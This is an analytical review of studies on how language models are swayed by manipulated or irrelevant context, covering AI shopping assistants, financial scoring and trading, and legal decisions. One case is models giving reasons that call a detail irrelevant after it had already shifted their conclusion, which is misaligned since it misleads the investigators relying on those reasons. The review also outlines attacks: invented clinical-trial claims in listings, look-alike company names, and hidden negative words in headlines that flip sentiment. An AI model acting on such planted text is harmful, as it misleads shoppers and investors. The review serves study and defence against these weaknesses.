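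The filters also can't separate honest sellers from dishonest ones. Nimase and colleagues call the rewrites "white-hat", a term for legitimate optimization, but a model told to add statistics or quotations may invent them. And the judge may flag a seller who adds a genuine statistic.

The test procedure can affect the result more than the method being tested. Nimase and colleagues rescored, under the shared conditions, the texts that StealthRank had produced with its own evaluation software. The average gain fell from about 2.3 places to 0.5. The two procedures differed in prompt format, request wording and how they handled list order, and the researchers did not test which of these differences mattered. CORE's 80.3% therefore can't be compared directly with the 24% in the table.

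### What a known name is worth

All of these experiments change a listing's text, but a model may also favour a product because it recognises the brand. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) measured this with skincare. Each list contained one real brand, such as CeraVe or Paula's Choice, and nine invented ones. All ten products had the same price, ingredients, number of reviews and rating of 4.5 stars. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each recommended one product, in English or Chinese. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. Real brands of charging cables and batteries were also chosen every time.

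This is less alarming than it sounds, because a known brand has a history that an unknown one lacks, so preferring it is a reasonable way to break a tie. Even a slight preference could settle every tie the same way, so choosing the known brand every time shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one.

To measure how strongly the models favor real brands, Chu and Hou had them choose between a real brand and an invented one, and gradually improved the invented one. With equal specifications, the invented brand won about 4% to 6% of the comparisons. With a rating 0.1 star higher, it won 64%. Linear interpolation between these results suggests that it would win half the time with a lead of 0.075 stars. A discount of 7.3% or 1.6 times as many reviews had the same effect. The models' response to ratings is defensible, because a gap of 0.1 star across thousands of genuine reviews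 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models differed widely. When the invented brand had a 0.1-star advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose it in 92% of comparisons and Gemini in 83%, but Claude in only 22%. Claude's figure stayed at or below 42.5% at every rating advantage tested. The claim that an advantage of less than 0.1 star ends the known brand's dominance therefore holds for the pooled results but not for Claude. When the invented brand was clearly better overall, however, the models chose it about 97% of the time.

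It is also unclear whether the models favour known names or avoid unfamiliar ones. When asked in Chinese for the top five sunscreen brands, the models named EltaMD at most 20% of the time, yet it won every trial in Chinese. Chu and Hou argue that the models do not generally distrust unfamiliar names, because small advantages were enough to overcome any distrust and because Anker's cables were harder to displace than Duracell's batteries. These results rule out a strong, uniform distrust, but a mild one could still decide between otherwise equal products.

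### An invented clinical trial

Chu and Hou next made the two products identical again and tested different kinds of sales pitch for the invented brand. The most effective kind claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and cited a nonexistent peer-reviewed clinical trial showing that it worked. With this pitch, the invented brand won 73% of the comparisons. It won 51% with claims that it was popular with other customers and 12% with warnings of limited stock.

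Chu and Hou found that a rating about 0.17 stars higher, a discount of 15.3% or 1.9 times as many reviews would each also produce a win rate of 73%. This conversion again depends on averaging the models. Claude chose the product with the invented trial 55% of the time, more often than it chose a product with any of the higher ratings, so no rating advantage in the test was equivalent to the claim for Claude. The 55% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from 24% to 85%.

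More elaborate claims did not always work better. When the pitch added a famous university, a journal and an award, the invented brand's win rate rose to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini and stayed near 100% with Gemini, but fell to 8.8% with Claude, perhaps because the longer list was implausible. A vague reference to dermatologists' advice produced a win rate of only 12% to 15% with each model.

Treating a clinical trial as evidence is reasonable, because a real trial would be a better guide to a moisturiser than a brand name. The seller manipulated the models by citing an invented trial, which they had no way to check. Chu and Hou sometimes describe their sales text as legitimate marketing, but their ethics section classes invented studies as potential false advertising. The strong results come from these invented studies, so the weak results for vague claims are a better guide to what a cautious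 advertiser could gain.

### When every challenger makes the same claim

If citing an invented trial helps one brand, others have a reason to do the same. Chu and Hou again used lists of ten brands, nine invented and one known, and varied how many of the invented brands cited a trial. The known brand's description was always neutral.

| Brands making the claim | Known brand recommended | Average share for each brand making the claim |
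|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The first brand to make the claim gets four fifths of the recommendations, but the gain almost disappears when all nine make it. An invented brand that stayed neutral while others made the claim never won in 1,414 trials. Each brand therefore does better by making the claim, whatever its rivals do. As more brands made the claim, the known brand recovered faster with some models than with others. With three brands making it, GPT-4o-mini recommended the known brand 22% of the time, and the other two models did so 72% of the time.

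Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that are best for each player leave all of them worse off. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the invented brands ended up slightly better off. Together they received no recommendations when none made the claim and about 6% when all did. They would be worse off only if the claims cost them more than that share was worth, for example through fines for false advertising.

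The reason for the known brand's recovery is also unclear. If the models had treated the claims as true, they should have preferred any of the nine products with a trial to the one without. Chu and Hou suggest that a claim shared by every challenger no longer distinguishes any of them, so the models fall back on the familiar name. The models may instead have treated similar evidence from nine unknown brands as a sign that the claims were unreliable. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference matters to buyers because discounting suspicious claims would protect them from false ones, but ignoring evidence just because it is repeated would also mean ignoring nine genuine trials.

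### Brand names in generative search

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 questions in Italian about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport to three models that can search the web: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They repeated the questions with and without web search and with different descriptions of the buyer, collecting 19,200 answers. With search available, the most popular fifth of brands, measured by Google searches for their names, appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

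Web search did not reduce the models' tilt toward popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred, whether the models' web search was on or off. However, Gemini used the web in only 44% of the answers where it could. Describing the buyer's budget and circumstances weakened the tilt somewhat, perhaps because the models could then use more than general popularity to choose brands. The tilt does not prove unfairness, since popular brands may also be better or easier to buy.

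In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five real product pages, with web search off, and changed only the brand and product names on one of them. The page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real names than under invented ones. The brand name accounted for about 0.30 of this and the product name for 0.14. Using a more popular real brand instead of a less popular one made no significant difference, so whether a brand is known at all seems to matter more here than how popular it is.

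The advantage is much smaller than in Chu and Hou's study, where known brands were chosen every time. This would be expected if the name matters mainly when products are otherwise equal, because real pages differ in many other ways.

Monaco and colleagues also rewrote the page in three styles, keeping every fact and nearly the same length. The average gain was 0.02 places, which could be chance. They conclude that standard optimization can't overcome a new brand's disadvantage, whereas Chu and Hou call that disadvantage fragile. The two results are compatible because Monaco and colleagues changed only how a page presented its facts, while Chu and Hou added new information about the brand, either a better rating or an invented trial, which moved the rankings much more.

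### Outside the list of ten

In these simulated shops, the model is given every product on the list. On the web, a retrieval system must first select the product, and the text that sways the model may not help with that. Chu and Hou tested a simple retrieval system that selected the products whose descriptions were most similar to the request. The known brands ranked near the bottom. When the system passed only five of the ten products to the model and no challenger made a clinical claim, the known brand was never among the five, so the model never recommended it. The invented trial made almost no difference to whether a product was among the five. Commercial search is more complex, so these results may not apply to it.

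Rewriting a product listing to raise its rank can have little overall effect if the assistant rarely sees the listing. If a listing reaches the assistant in one out of 20 relevant searches, and a rewrite lifts it to first place in 24% of those searches, the rewrite changes the top recommendation in only about 1% of all relevant searches.

A fixed list of products also leaves out the assistant's choice of what to search for. When Monaco and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 travel questions, its first search included the brand's name for 45% of the mentions of the most popular brands, compared with 7% for the least popular. A lesser-known company can't fix this by improving its product page, because the assistant chooses which brands to search for before it reads any page.

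Third-party pages also influence recommendations. In 36% of the brand mentions that Monaco and colleagues could check, the only sources that named the brand were third-party pages. Simulations built from sellers' listings leave out this influence, along with paid placement, changing prices and stock, personal recommendations and the shopper's follow-up questions. They may overstate how much a seller can achieve by editing a listing, and they miss any effect the seller could have by placing favourable articles on other sites.

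## Tests on financial documents and simulated trading

When listed companies describe themselves to investors, they have a stake in the outcome, much as sellers do when they describe products to shoppers. Every quarter, executives present their results in an earnings call, where they read a prepared statement and take questions. Analysts then write reports on the company, and news agencies write headlines about it. Researchers have tested how a language model's assessment of a company changes when they alter one of these texts or only the accompanying request.

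### Telling the model what a score is for

An AI model can score a company differently when told what the score is for, even if the company's documents and the scoring task stay the same. For *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, a working paper from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls from S&P 500 companies and rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. They sent two versions of every request, identical except that one included a sentence stating that the score would later help predict the company's stock return for the month.

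The test covered January 2022 to December 2024, but GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, so for the earlier months the model could have learned in training what happened to a company after the call. To see how well the scores predicted returns, the researchers calculated what an investor would have earned each month by buying the 20% of companies with the highest scores and betting against the 20% with the lowest.

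| Months | Return with purpose hidden | Return with purpose stated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training data ended | 1.07% | 1.55% | 0.48 points |
| After the training data ended | 2.24% | 2.27% | 0.03 points |

Stating the purpose added about half a percentage point a month, or 6 points a year, but only in the months that the training data covered. If stating it had made the model read the calls more carefully, it should have helped in the later months too. Cao and colleagues conclude that the stated purpose led the model to adjust its scores using what it had learned about later events. The later period lasted only 15 months, so a small lasting benefit could have gone unnoticed.

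Gemini 2.5 showed a slightly larger effect than GPT-4o-mini. For Gemini, the change in a company's rank caused by stating the purpose predicted its return about 60% as strongly as an equal difference in the original ranks, compared with about 53% for GPT-4o-mini. Both effects fell to roughly zero in months after the model's training data ended. Gemini's data ended in January 2025, just after the stated test period, so its comparison must also use later months that the paper does not specify.

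These figures describe the effect on predictions. The paper does not give the average change in scores, but it includes one example of a large change, from GPT-5. On a call in April 2023, the managers of First Republic Bank told investors that deposits had stabilised after a run on the bank. GPT-5 scored the call at 0.3 without the purpose and −0.55 with it. In its written reasoning for the lower score, the model cited the bank's failure on 1 May, a week after the call. For the higher score, it used only what the managers had said.

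Look-ahead bias is the use of information that did not exist at the time of a simulated decision. An analyst who tests a strategy on old calls could mistake this hindsight for skill and expect it to continue. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 26.8% acknowledged the problem.

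Leaving the purpose out of the request may not be enough. When Cao and colleagues preceded the request with an exchange in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns, the effect was as large as when they stated the purpose outright. An assistant that keeps notes from past conversations might similarly infer the purpose from them. Telling the model to check its own reasoning for hindsight reduced the effect by about 45%, and the remaining effect was only weakly significant.

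A second task suggests that a model may use some hindsight even when it isn't told what its answers are for. GPT-4o-mini rated how much competition each company faced, and the researchers used the ratings to predict earnings. When the model wasn't told this purpose, the link between the ratings and later earnings was about 75% weaker for documents from after its training data ended. This could be chance, but it would also happen if the model had used some knowledge of later results when rating the earlier documents. The safest test therefore uses only documents from after that date. But Kong and colleagues warn that models sometimes know about events after their stated cutoff.

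### Following a human analyst

An analyst's report on a company often opens with a rating of its shares, followed by several pages of explanation. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 such reports and gave language models three versions of each: the original, one without the opening sentence that contains the rating, and one with the rating changed. The models had to give their own rating of the shares as bullish (likely to do well), neutral or bearish (likely to do badly).

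The table shows six of the 19 models. The paper's list of models calls the first two GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1.

| Model | Agreed with analyst, no rating shown | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Gave the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.0% | 97.1% | 46.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
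| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

Agreement was high even without the rating because the rest of the report still argued for the analyst's view. Removing the opening sentence hides only the rating, so this version is not a true blind condition.

Across all 19 models, the share of false ratings averages 38%, although Hu and Zhao's text gives about 30%. Some of these answers would have differed from the analyst's anyway. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on about 13% of the reports when it saw no rating. Even if all those answers matched the false rating, the false rating would still explain about 20 of GPT-5's 33.5 points. By the same calculation, it explains at least 38 points for GPT-4 but possibly none for Gemma-7B.

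Following the false rating is hard to defend, because it means giving one sentence more weight than the pages of analysis that follow and contradict it. In one example, Hu and Zhao changed the rating of the software company Oracle from "hold" to "sell", but the next sentence still expressed relief about the terms of a deal between Oracle and TikTok.

It is much less clear whether following real analysts costs investors money. Hu and Zhao compared the analysts' ratings with how the shares performed over the next 60 trading days, adjusted for market movements. They labelled the best 30% of outcomes each year bullish, the worst 30% bearish and the rest neutral. The analysts were right 33.1% of the time. They had rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 26 of the 8,868 bearish. GPT-5 was right 33.0% of the time with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it.

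However, always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. Neither the analysts nor the models did better than that, so the test can't show whether independent judgment would have helped.

Hu and Zhao tried two ways to make the models more independent. One was to remove every sentence with a strongly opinionated word, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 33.9% to 35.9% and GPT-5's from 33.6% to 34.2%. This also removes any facts in those sentences.

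The other method trained the models further on pairs of answers, teaching them to prefer one answer in each pair. The preferred answer set aside the analyst's opinions and reasoned towards what the shares actually did, while the rejected answer followed the analyst. Qwen3-8B was right 33.1% of the time on the original reports before this training, and 38.2% of the time after it. Llama-3-8B improved from 33.4% to 37.1%, and Qwen2-7B from 33.1% to 35.2%.

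Hu and Zhao say that the training made the models less likely to follow analysts, but they report only accuracy, not how often the trained models adopted a false rating. The models may just have learned to answer "neutral" more often, which would have improved their accuracy because the analysts were bullish far more often than the outcomes justified.

### Writing for machines and for people

If investors use software to decide what to buy, companies have a reason to adapt their wording to it. Two of the researchers behind the study of stated purposes, with other colleagues, documented this earlier in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023). Much of the software at that time judged a report's tone by counting words from a published list of negative terms. Companies whose reports had more machine readers came to use fewer of those words, which they could do without changing any figures.

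Companies can test their wording on current language models, even though these models do not rely on a fixed list of words. Before each earnings call, a company could privately have a model score drafts of its statement and revise them by trial and error, the method that worked best on product listings. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, points out that managers could experiment with different framings of the same message.

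Matera mainly examines how human analysts respond to such framings, using 35,203 calls about annual results from 5,370 American companies. The study fitted statistical models to predict, from the text of a call, what analysts will forecast and what the company will earn. A language model then rewrote the executives' statements to change their emphasis, for example by making them more optimistic, while keeping the figures the same. Comparing how much the rewriting changes each prediction shows whether analysts respond too much or too little to each kind of wording.

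For a $100 share, more optimistic wording raised the predicted value of analysts' forecast of annual earnings by about 35 cents, but raised predicted actual earnings by only 26 cents. Wording that expressed more uncertainty lowered the predicted forecast by 9 cents and predicted actual earnings by 41 cents. Analysts therefore seem to overreact to optimism and greatly underreact to uncertainty. A company could benefit from adding cheerful phrases, but would gain less from removing expressions of doubt.

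These are statistical predictions, since no analyst read the rewritten statements. The exact size of the overreaction is also uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives the same figure for the effect of optimism on actual earnings as for the effect of confidence, which may be a copying error. Optimistic wording predicts earnings because managers tend to sound cheerful when business is good. Rewriting a statement does not change a company's earnings, so the justified response to a rewrite alone is zero, not 26 cents, and the overreaction would be the full 35 cents.

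People and models may also reinforce each other's errors. Kong and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models tended to make neutral or negative text sound more positive when they summarized it. An analyst who reads such a summary instead of the call could then overreact to an account that is already too favourable. None of these studies gave the same rewritten calls to people and models, so they can't show which are easier to sway.

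### Headlines that software misreads

Some changes to a text are invisible to people but affect how software processes it. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested two such changes on a simulated trading system. One altered the company's name so that it looked the same to readers but the software processed it as different text. The other added negative words that were hidden from readers but processed by the software.

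The system traded shares in ten large American companies, including Nvidia, Tesla and JPMorgan. It combined a forecast based on past prices with the sentiment of the day's headlines, as rated by FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial text. Starting with $1 million, it gained 19.22% over 14 months from February 2024. A version that used only prices gained 7.9%.

FinBERT is an older, small model, far less capable than current assistants. With altered company names, the software failed to match 99.1% of headlines to the right company, although FinBERT usually still classified the news correctly as good or bad. The hidden words reversed FinBERT's sentiment rating for 65.6% of headlines (the paper's introduction gives 67%). In one trial, the ratings of seven of nine headlines about Nvidia changed from positive to negative.

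In each trial, the researchers altered all the headlines about one company on one day, then let the system trade normally for the rest of the 14 months. On average, the altered names reduced the final return by 3.67 percentage points, and the hidden words reduced it by 3.18. The larger loss was about $37,000, almost a fifth of the system's profit. The system still made money, so its owner might not have noticed anything wrong.

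Such a large average loss from one day's news about one company reflects the trading system as much as the language model. A changed trade also changes how much money is available for later trades, so its effects can build up. Altering the news about Tesla on 28 February 2024 lowered the return by 17.7 points with either method, while altering Nvidia's name the next day raised it by 4.58 points. The identical loss for Tesla suggests that it came from missing one valuable trade, so an accidental gap in the news feed might have done similar damage.

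Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models. The table shows how often some of them matched a headline to the right company and how often the hidden words reversed its sentiment.

| Model | Right company, original headline | Right company, altered name | Sentiment reversed by hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86% |
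| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 66% |

The newer general-purpose models usually recognised altered names better than the specialised financial models did. OpenAI's o3 detected the changes and corrected for them in most cases. It was less reliable with hidden words, and o3 Pro did much worse than o3 on both tests, so a more expensive model is not necessarily safer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

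According to the paper, altered names changed the trading system's return by an average of 0.5 points with o3, 2.0 with GPT-5 and about 4 with FinGPT. These averages count gains and losses alike. They also need caution because, for all nine additional models, the reported share of days on which the attack affected trading equals, to one decimal place, the percentage-point fall in correctly matched headlines. The two figures would be unlikely to match so exactly if the researchers had measured them separately, so some of the trading results for these models may be estimates.

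The researchers also wrote a small program that restored the altered names before the model read them. It worked every time in their tests, but it recognises only the substitutions on its list.

Wording that people can see may also mislead financial models. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used a program to write fluent text meant to change a model's answer when added to a tweet or news item. The attack succeeded in up to 93.4% of attempts on FinBERT and in 75% on a version trained to resist such attacks. When FinRobot, an AI agent for financial analysis, ran on the small open model Qwen3-8B, the attack lowered its accuracy from 89% to 36%.

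These results do not show how current commercial assistants would respond. Even the largest models that Liu and colleagues tested were small open ones, and their method needs access to a model's internal workings.

It is also unclear how many of the changed answers were mistakes. The method is supposed to preserve the meaning of the original text, but the evidence for this is a similarity score calculated by software. A language model rated how natural the text sounded. If an added sentence made the news less favourable, a less favourable answer could be correct. Human readers would need to label the altered texts to settle this.

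### What simulated trading leaves out

Rizvani and colleagues used historical prices, which stayed the same whatever the simulated system bought or sold. In a real market, other traders would react. If many systems misread the same headline, their trades could push the price down and cause larger losses. Traders who read the headline correctly could then buy the shares cheaply, which would help bring the price back up.

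The simulation also gave the attacker control of every headline about the chosen company that day. An attacker who controlled one publisher could not alter the other publishers' headlines, so a system with several independent sources could detect that one disagreed with the rest. This protection would be weaker for a small company in the news once a week, but the simulation included only large companies with frequent coverage.

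No person reviewed the simulated trades either. A trader might notice that the system had recorded no news about Nvidia on a day when the company was widely covered, or that it had rated a positive headline as very negative. Human review would be less useful for a system that has to trade within seconds. When Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. The researchers chose whom to invite, and the survey measured opinions, not how often such errors occur.

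This research also has gaps in how it treats costs and failed companies. Rizvani and colleagues deducted trading fees and allowed for slightly worse prices than expected, but Cao and colleagues calculated returns without trading costs. Kong and colleagues add that running a large model costs money and that traders can miss the best price if the model responds slowly. Only two of the 164 papers they reviewed (1.2%) discussed the problem of leaving out companies that had failed or left the stock exchange. A test without such companies cannot show whether a model would recognise a failing company, such as First Republic, when its managers sound reassuring.

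## Simulated investigations and forensic evidence

Contextual bias occurs when facts irrelevant to whether a suspect committed the crime change how an investigator, forensic examiner or judge reads the evidence. Such misleading details can end up in a case file without anyone trying to sway the outcome, whereas companies choose the words that investors read about them. A language model used in a criminal case would advise or replace people who have this bias themselves, so it makes sense to compare the model with people.

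### Judges and irrelevant details

In *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, Rassin (2020) gave 105 Dutch criminal trial judges a ten-page file about a street assault. Every judge saw the same evidence about who did it. The victim and his girlfriend had picked the suspect from photographs, two acquaintances had testified against him, and he had confessed, but an eyewitness had not recognised him.

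The other details came in two versions. In one, the victim had mild, temporary memory loss, and the suspect was mentally healthy and had one childhood offence on his record. In the other, the victim had permanently lost his memory and his ability to use language, and the suspect was a psychopath with three earlier assaults on his record. The suspect also looked less trustworthy in his photograph, and the evidence in his favour came later in the file. 32% of the judges voted to convict with the first version, and 62% with the second.

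The details also affected what the judges wanted to investigate next. Among those who read the harsher version, 95% asked for the couple's clothes to be tested for the suspect's DNA, compared with 66% of the others. In the same group, 33% asked whether the police had questioned him properly, compared with 56% of the others. Rassin interprets this as a preference for investigations that confirm guilt, although a DNA test can also clear a suspect.

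Because all the details changed together, the study can't show which of them mattered. Some of the 30-point gap may also reflect sound reasoning. A record of assaults helps predict future assaults, as Rassin acknowledges, but judges are not supposed to treat it as evidence. Because legally irrelevant details can still carry information, it is hard to say how much of a model's response to them is an error.

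### Personal details in murder mysteries

Lee, Kang and Shin (*Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, 2026) tested whether language models have a similar bias. They wrote neutral versions of murder mysteries, then added details about gender, race or relationships and checked whether the models' reasoning and conclusions changed. Every model was affected to some degree. Models would describe a detail as irrelevant when their conclusions had already shifted towards it. The judge models in earlier experiments similarly explained their choices without mentioning the labels that had swayed them.

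Relationships, especially hostile ones, had much more effect than race or gender. Lee and colleagues think developers have concentrated on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships. They may be right, but the effect could also arise because a hostile relationship can be a motive, and detectives have good reason to ask who disliked the victim. Giving weight to hostility is an error only if the other clues already settle who did it. Denying that it mattered is harder to defend, because an investigator who reads the denial will not think to discount the conclusion.

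The largest model was the most stable, but several small models did better than much larger ones. The added details also changed the reasoning in many cases where the model still reached the right conclusion. That would matter in a real investigation, where detectives may use the reasoning to decide whom to interview next.

### The same evidence in a different order

The order of the evidence is a cleaner test than personal details, because order carries no information about guilt. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models read the parts in either order and rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10.

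Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training had already taken the same test, and they gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. In other research, judges convicted more often when they read the incriminating evidence first, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the task. If later evidence counted for more with the Dutch judges in Rassin's study, putting the favourable evidence late would have helped the suspect, and the other details must have hurt him more than the 30-point gap suggests.

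The order had a clear effect on GPT-4o's ratings and a smaller one on those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. In half the trials, the models also rated guilt after the first part. This extra rating changed the final one, as it had for people, although GPT-4o's pattern differed from theirs. A police force that uses a model for a first screening and again for a later review could therefore get a different final answer than if it had asked only once. Bessis and colleagues also tried prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or written justification, but none reliably removed the effects.

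### Charging memos from police reports

After an arrest in the United States, a prosecutor usually decides whether to file charges, drop the case or send the suspect to an alternative such as a drug court. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) tested how a language model would handle this decision, using 20 real police reports on arrests for shoplifting, drug possession and possession with intent to sell. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, wrote a legal memo on each report and scored the case out of 100, with scores above 50 in favour of filing charges.

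The researchers gave each suspect 30 names, half typical of Black men and half of White men, and stated his race. They used four prompts and ran each combination 30 times, for about 144,000 responses. Scores for White suspects were less than half a point higher, a difference that could be due to chance, although the researchers had expected to find racial bias.

The average score favoured charges in nearly every condition. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because every report described an arrest, so charges may often have been reasonable, and no prosecutors scored the same reports for comparison.

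For a better test, the researchers added a legal problem to a second version of each report. Minor problems were small inconsistencies that left the main evidence intact. Moderate ones cast doubt on whether some of the evidence was reliable or admissible. Severe ones undermined the whole case, for example through an unconstitutional search or a fact that meant no crime had taken place. The table shows how many points each kind of problem took off the score, calculated from the study's statistical model.

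| Prompt | Minor problem | Moderate problem | Severe problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, for a defence lawyer | 4.0 | 5.8 | 35.2 |
| Detailed, for a prosecutor | 4.1 | 6.1 | 31.7 |
| Short, for a defence lawyer | 1.8 | 1.2 | 15.0 |
| Short, for a prosecutor | 2.5 | 2.6 | 27.7 |

The small response to minor problems may be right, since the researchers designed those problems to weaken the case only slightly. The response to moderate problems is harder to defend, because a prosecutor who learns that a court might exclude important evidence should lower the estimate by more than one to six points.

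The short prompts produced smaller reductions and higher scores overall, about 11 points higher when the memo was for a defence lawyer. Pulvino and colleagues conclude that a prosecutor with little AI experience would get more biased advice. However, the prosecutor prompts differed in more than length. The short one asked for a score out of ten and offered only charges or dismissal. The detailed one used the 100-point scale, offered a diversion program and told the model to consider caseloads and limited resources. Any of these differences could have lowered the detailed prompt's scores.

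The model's role had a modest effect. The prosecutor prompt produced scores 6.6 points higher than the defence lawyer prompt in the detailed version, and 3.3 points higher in the short version. Pulvino and colleagues treat the high scores in the defence condition as strong evidence that the model leans towards prosecution whatever its role. But they wrote the defence prompts to find out what the lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, so a high score may be an accurate forecast and doesn't show that the model favours prosecution.

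Some of the memos were poor even as forecasts. In one drug case, the model predicted charges while noting that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. In a shoplifting case, it wrote that the suspects had left without paying, although, according to the police report, they had paid.

The researchers also searched the memos for words that indicated particular themes. With the detailed prompts, over 40% of the prosecutor memos and 20% of the defence memos referred to public safety, which seems high for low-level offences by people whose criminal history was unknown. But the word list was broad and included "order" and "serious", which can appear in a memo that has nothing to do with danger to the public. The list for legal problems included "accused", so a memo could be counted as identifying a problem without mentioning one.

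The results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and can't show how current models would handle the same reports. Pulvino and colleagues argue that newer models will have their own leanings, possibly including racial ones that the older model was too crude to show. Testing this would require both newer models and experienced prosecutors to score the flawed reports.

### Models on a mock jury

Other experiments compare models with people. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2023 study in which people read an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial. The defendant was Black or White and worked as a landscaper or a dentist. He faced one accuser or five, who reported the assault after 5, 20 or 35 years. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced, each judged the 24 versions 32 times.

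The models estimated the probability of guilt at about 64% on average, compared with 59% for people, but they returned a guilty verdict only 21% of the time, while people did so 49% of the time. If both groups' estimates followed a bell curve, people convicted when their estimate exceeded roughly 60%, and the models when theirs exceeded roughly 74%. The models therefore seem to have required stronger evidence to convict, though neither threshold is close to certainty.

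The models' estimates varied much less than people's. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1. For people it was between 22 and 32, depending on the version of the case. The comparison understates the difference, because only the models' figures include variation between versions.

This steadiness is less reassuring than it looks, because all 768 of o1's answers come from one model, while a jury consists of different people who can oppose one another's prejudices. A slight prejudice in the model would affect every case in which a court used it. Claude's answers varied little because it almost never convicted. In two of the paper's analyses, its odds of returning a guilty verdict were only 1% to 2% of o1's.

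The models also responded to the defendant's race and occupation, which the researchers varied. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones, which corresponds to conviction rates of roughly 24% and 18%. People had also been harsher on White defendants. The models' odds of convicting were 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. These effects are hard to justify, since neither race nor occupation was evidence about the assault.

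The number of accusers had by far the largest effect. Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of conviction by 18, which would mean a conviction rate of roughly 39% instead of 3%. Sun and colleagues call this a bias, and many legal systems restrict such evidence because it can prejudice a jury. But similar reports from five people provide more evidence than a report from one, though how much more depends on whether the accusers influenced each other. A shorter delay before reporting also raised the conviction rate, which may be reasonable if memory fades.

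The researchers expected o1 to show less bias because it reasons before answering, but its estimates responded most strongly to the number of accusers and the delay. When o1 saw two transcripts side by side and had to say who was more likely to be guilty, it picked the landscaper every time, contrary to the general pattern on social status. Asking a model to compare two defendants directly is therefore a poor way to find out how it would treat them separately.

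Before giving a verdict, the models had to answer nine questions, such as how typical a sex offender the defendant seemed and how ashamed they felt of his behaviour. In a pilot without these questions, GPT-4o and Claude returned guilty verdicts 26% of the time. As in Bessis and colleagues' test, the answers to the questions may have affected the final verdict.

### A smaller halo and a larger victim effect

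The halo effect is the tendency to let one impressive quality, such as a prestigious job, influence unrelated judgments. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested both effects on DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5. Each test changed one detail of a short story and used up to ten usable answers per version of the story. The table compares the models' results with those of people in earlier research.

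| Effect measured | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Damages a prestigious company must pay, relative to an ordinary one | 3.0 times | 1.6 to 3.0 times |
| Extra prison time for a doctor, compared with a receptionist | 8 months | −3 to 13 months |
| Rise in the likelihood of a death sentence when an expert witness comes from Ohio State instead of Yale (10-point scale) | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points |
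| Rise in a student's moral rating after a classmate breaks her iPad (9-point scale) | 0.5 points | 0.5 to 1.9 points |

The expert's university influenced the models much less than it influenced people, while the broken iPad usually influenced them more. Most of the models also showed a smaller halo effect for companies than people did, but the human figure comes from real lawsuits, in which famous firms may differ from ordinary ones in wealth or conduct. That makes it an unfair comparison for a story in which only the company's prestige changes. Claude refused to answer the questions about the doctor and the expert witness, so those results cover only four models.

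Individual answers varied widely. Gemini's awards against companies ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and some models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. With this much variation, even an average of ten answers can change substantially by chance. These models may have been less biased than people on average, but a defendant would receive a single answer, which could be far from that average.

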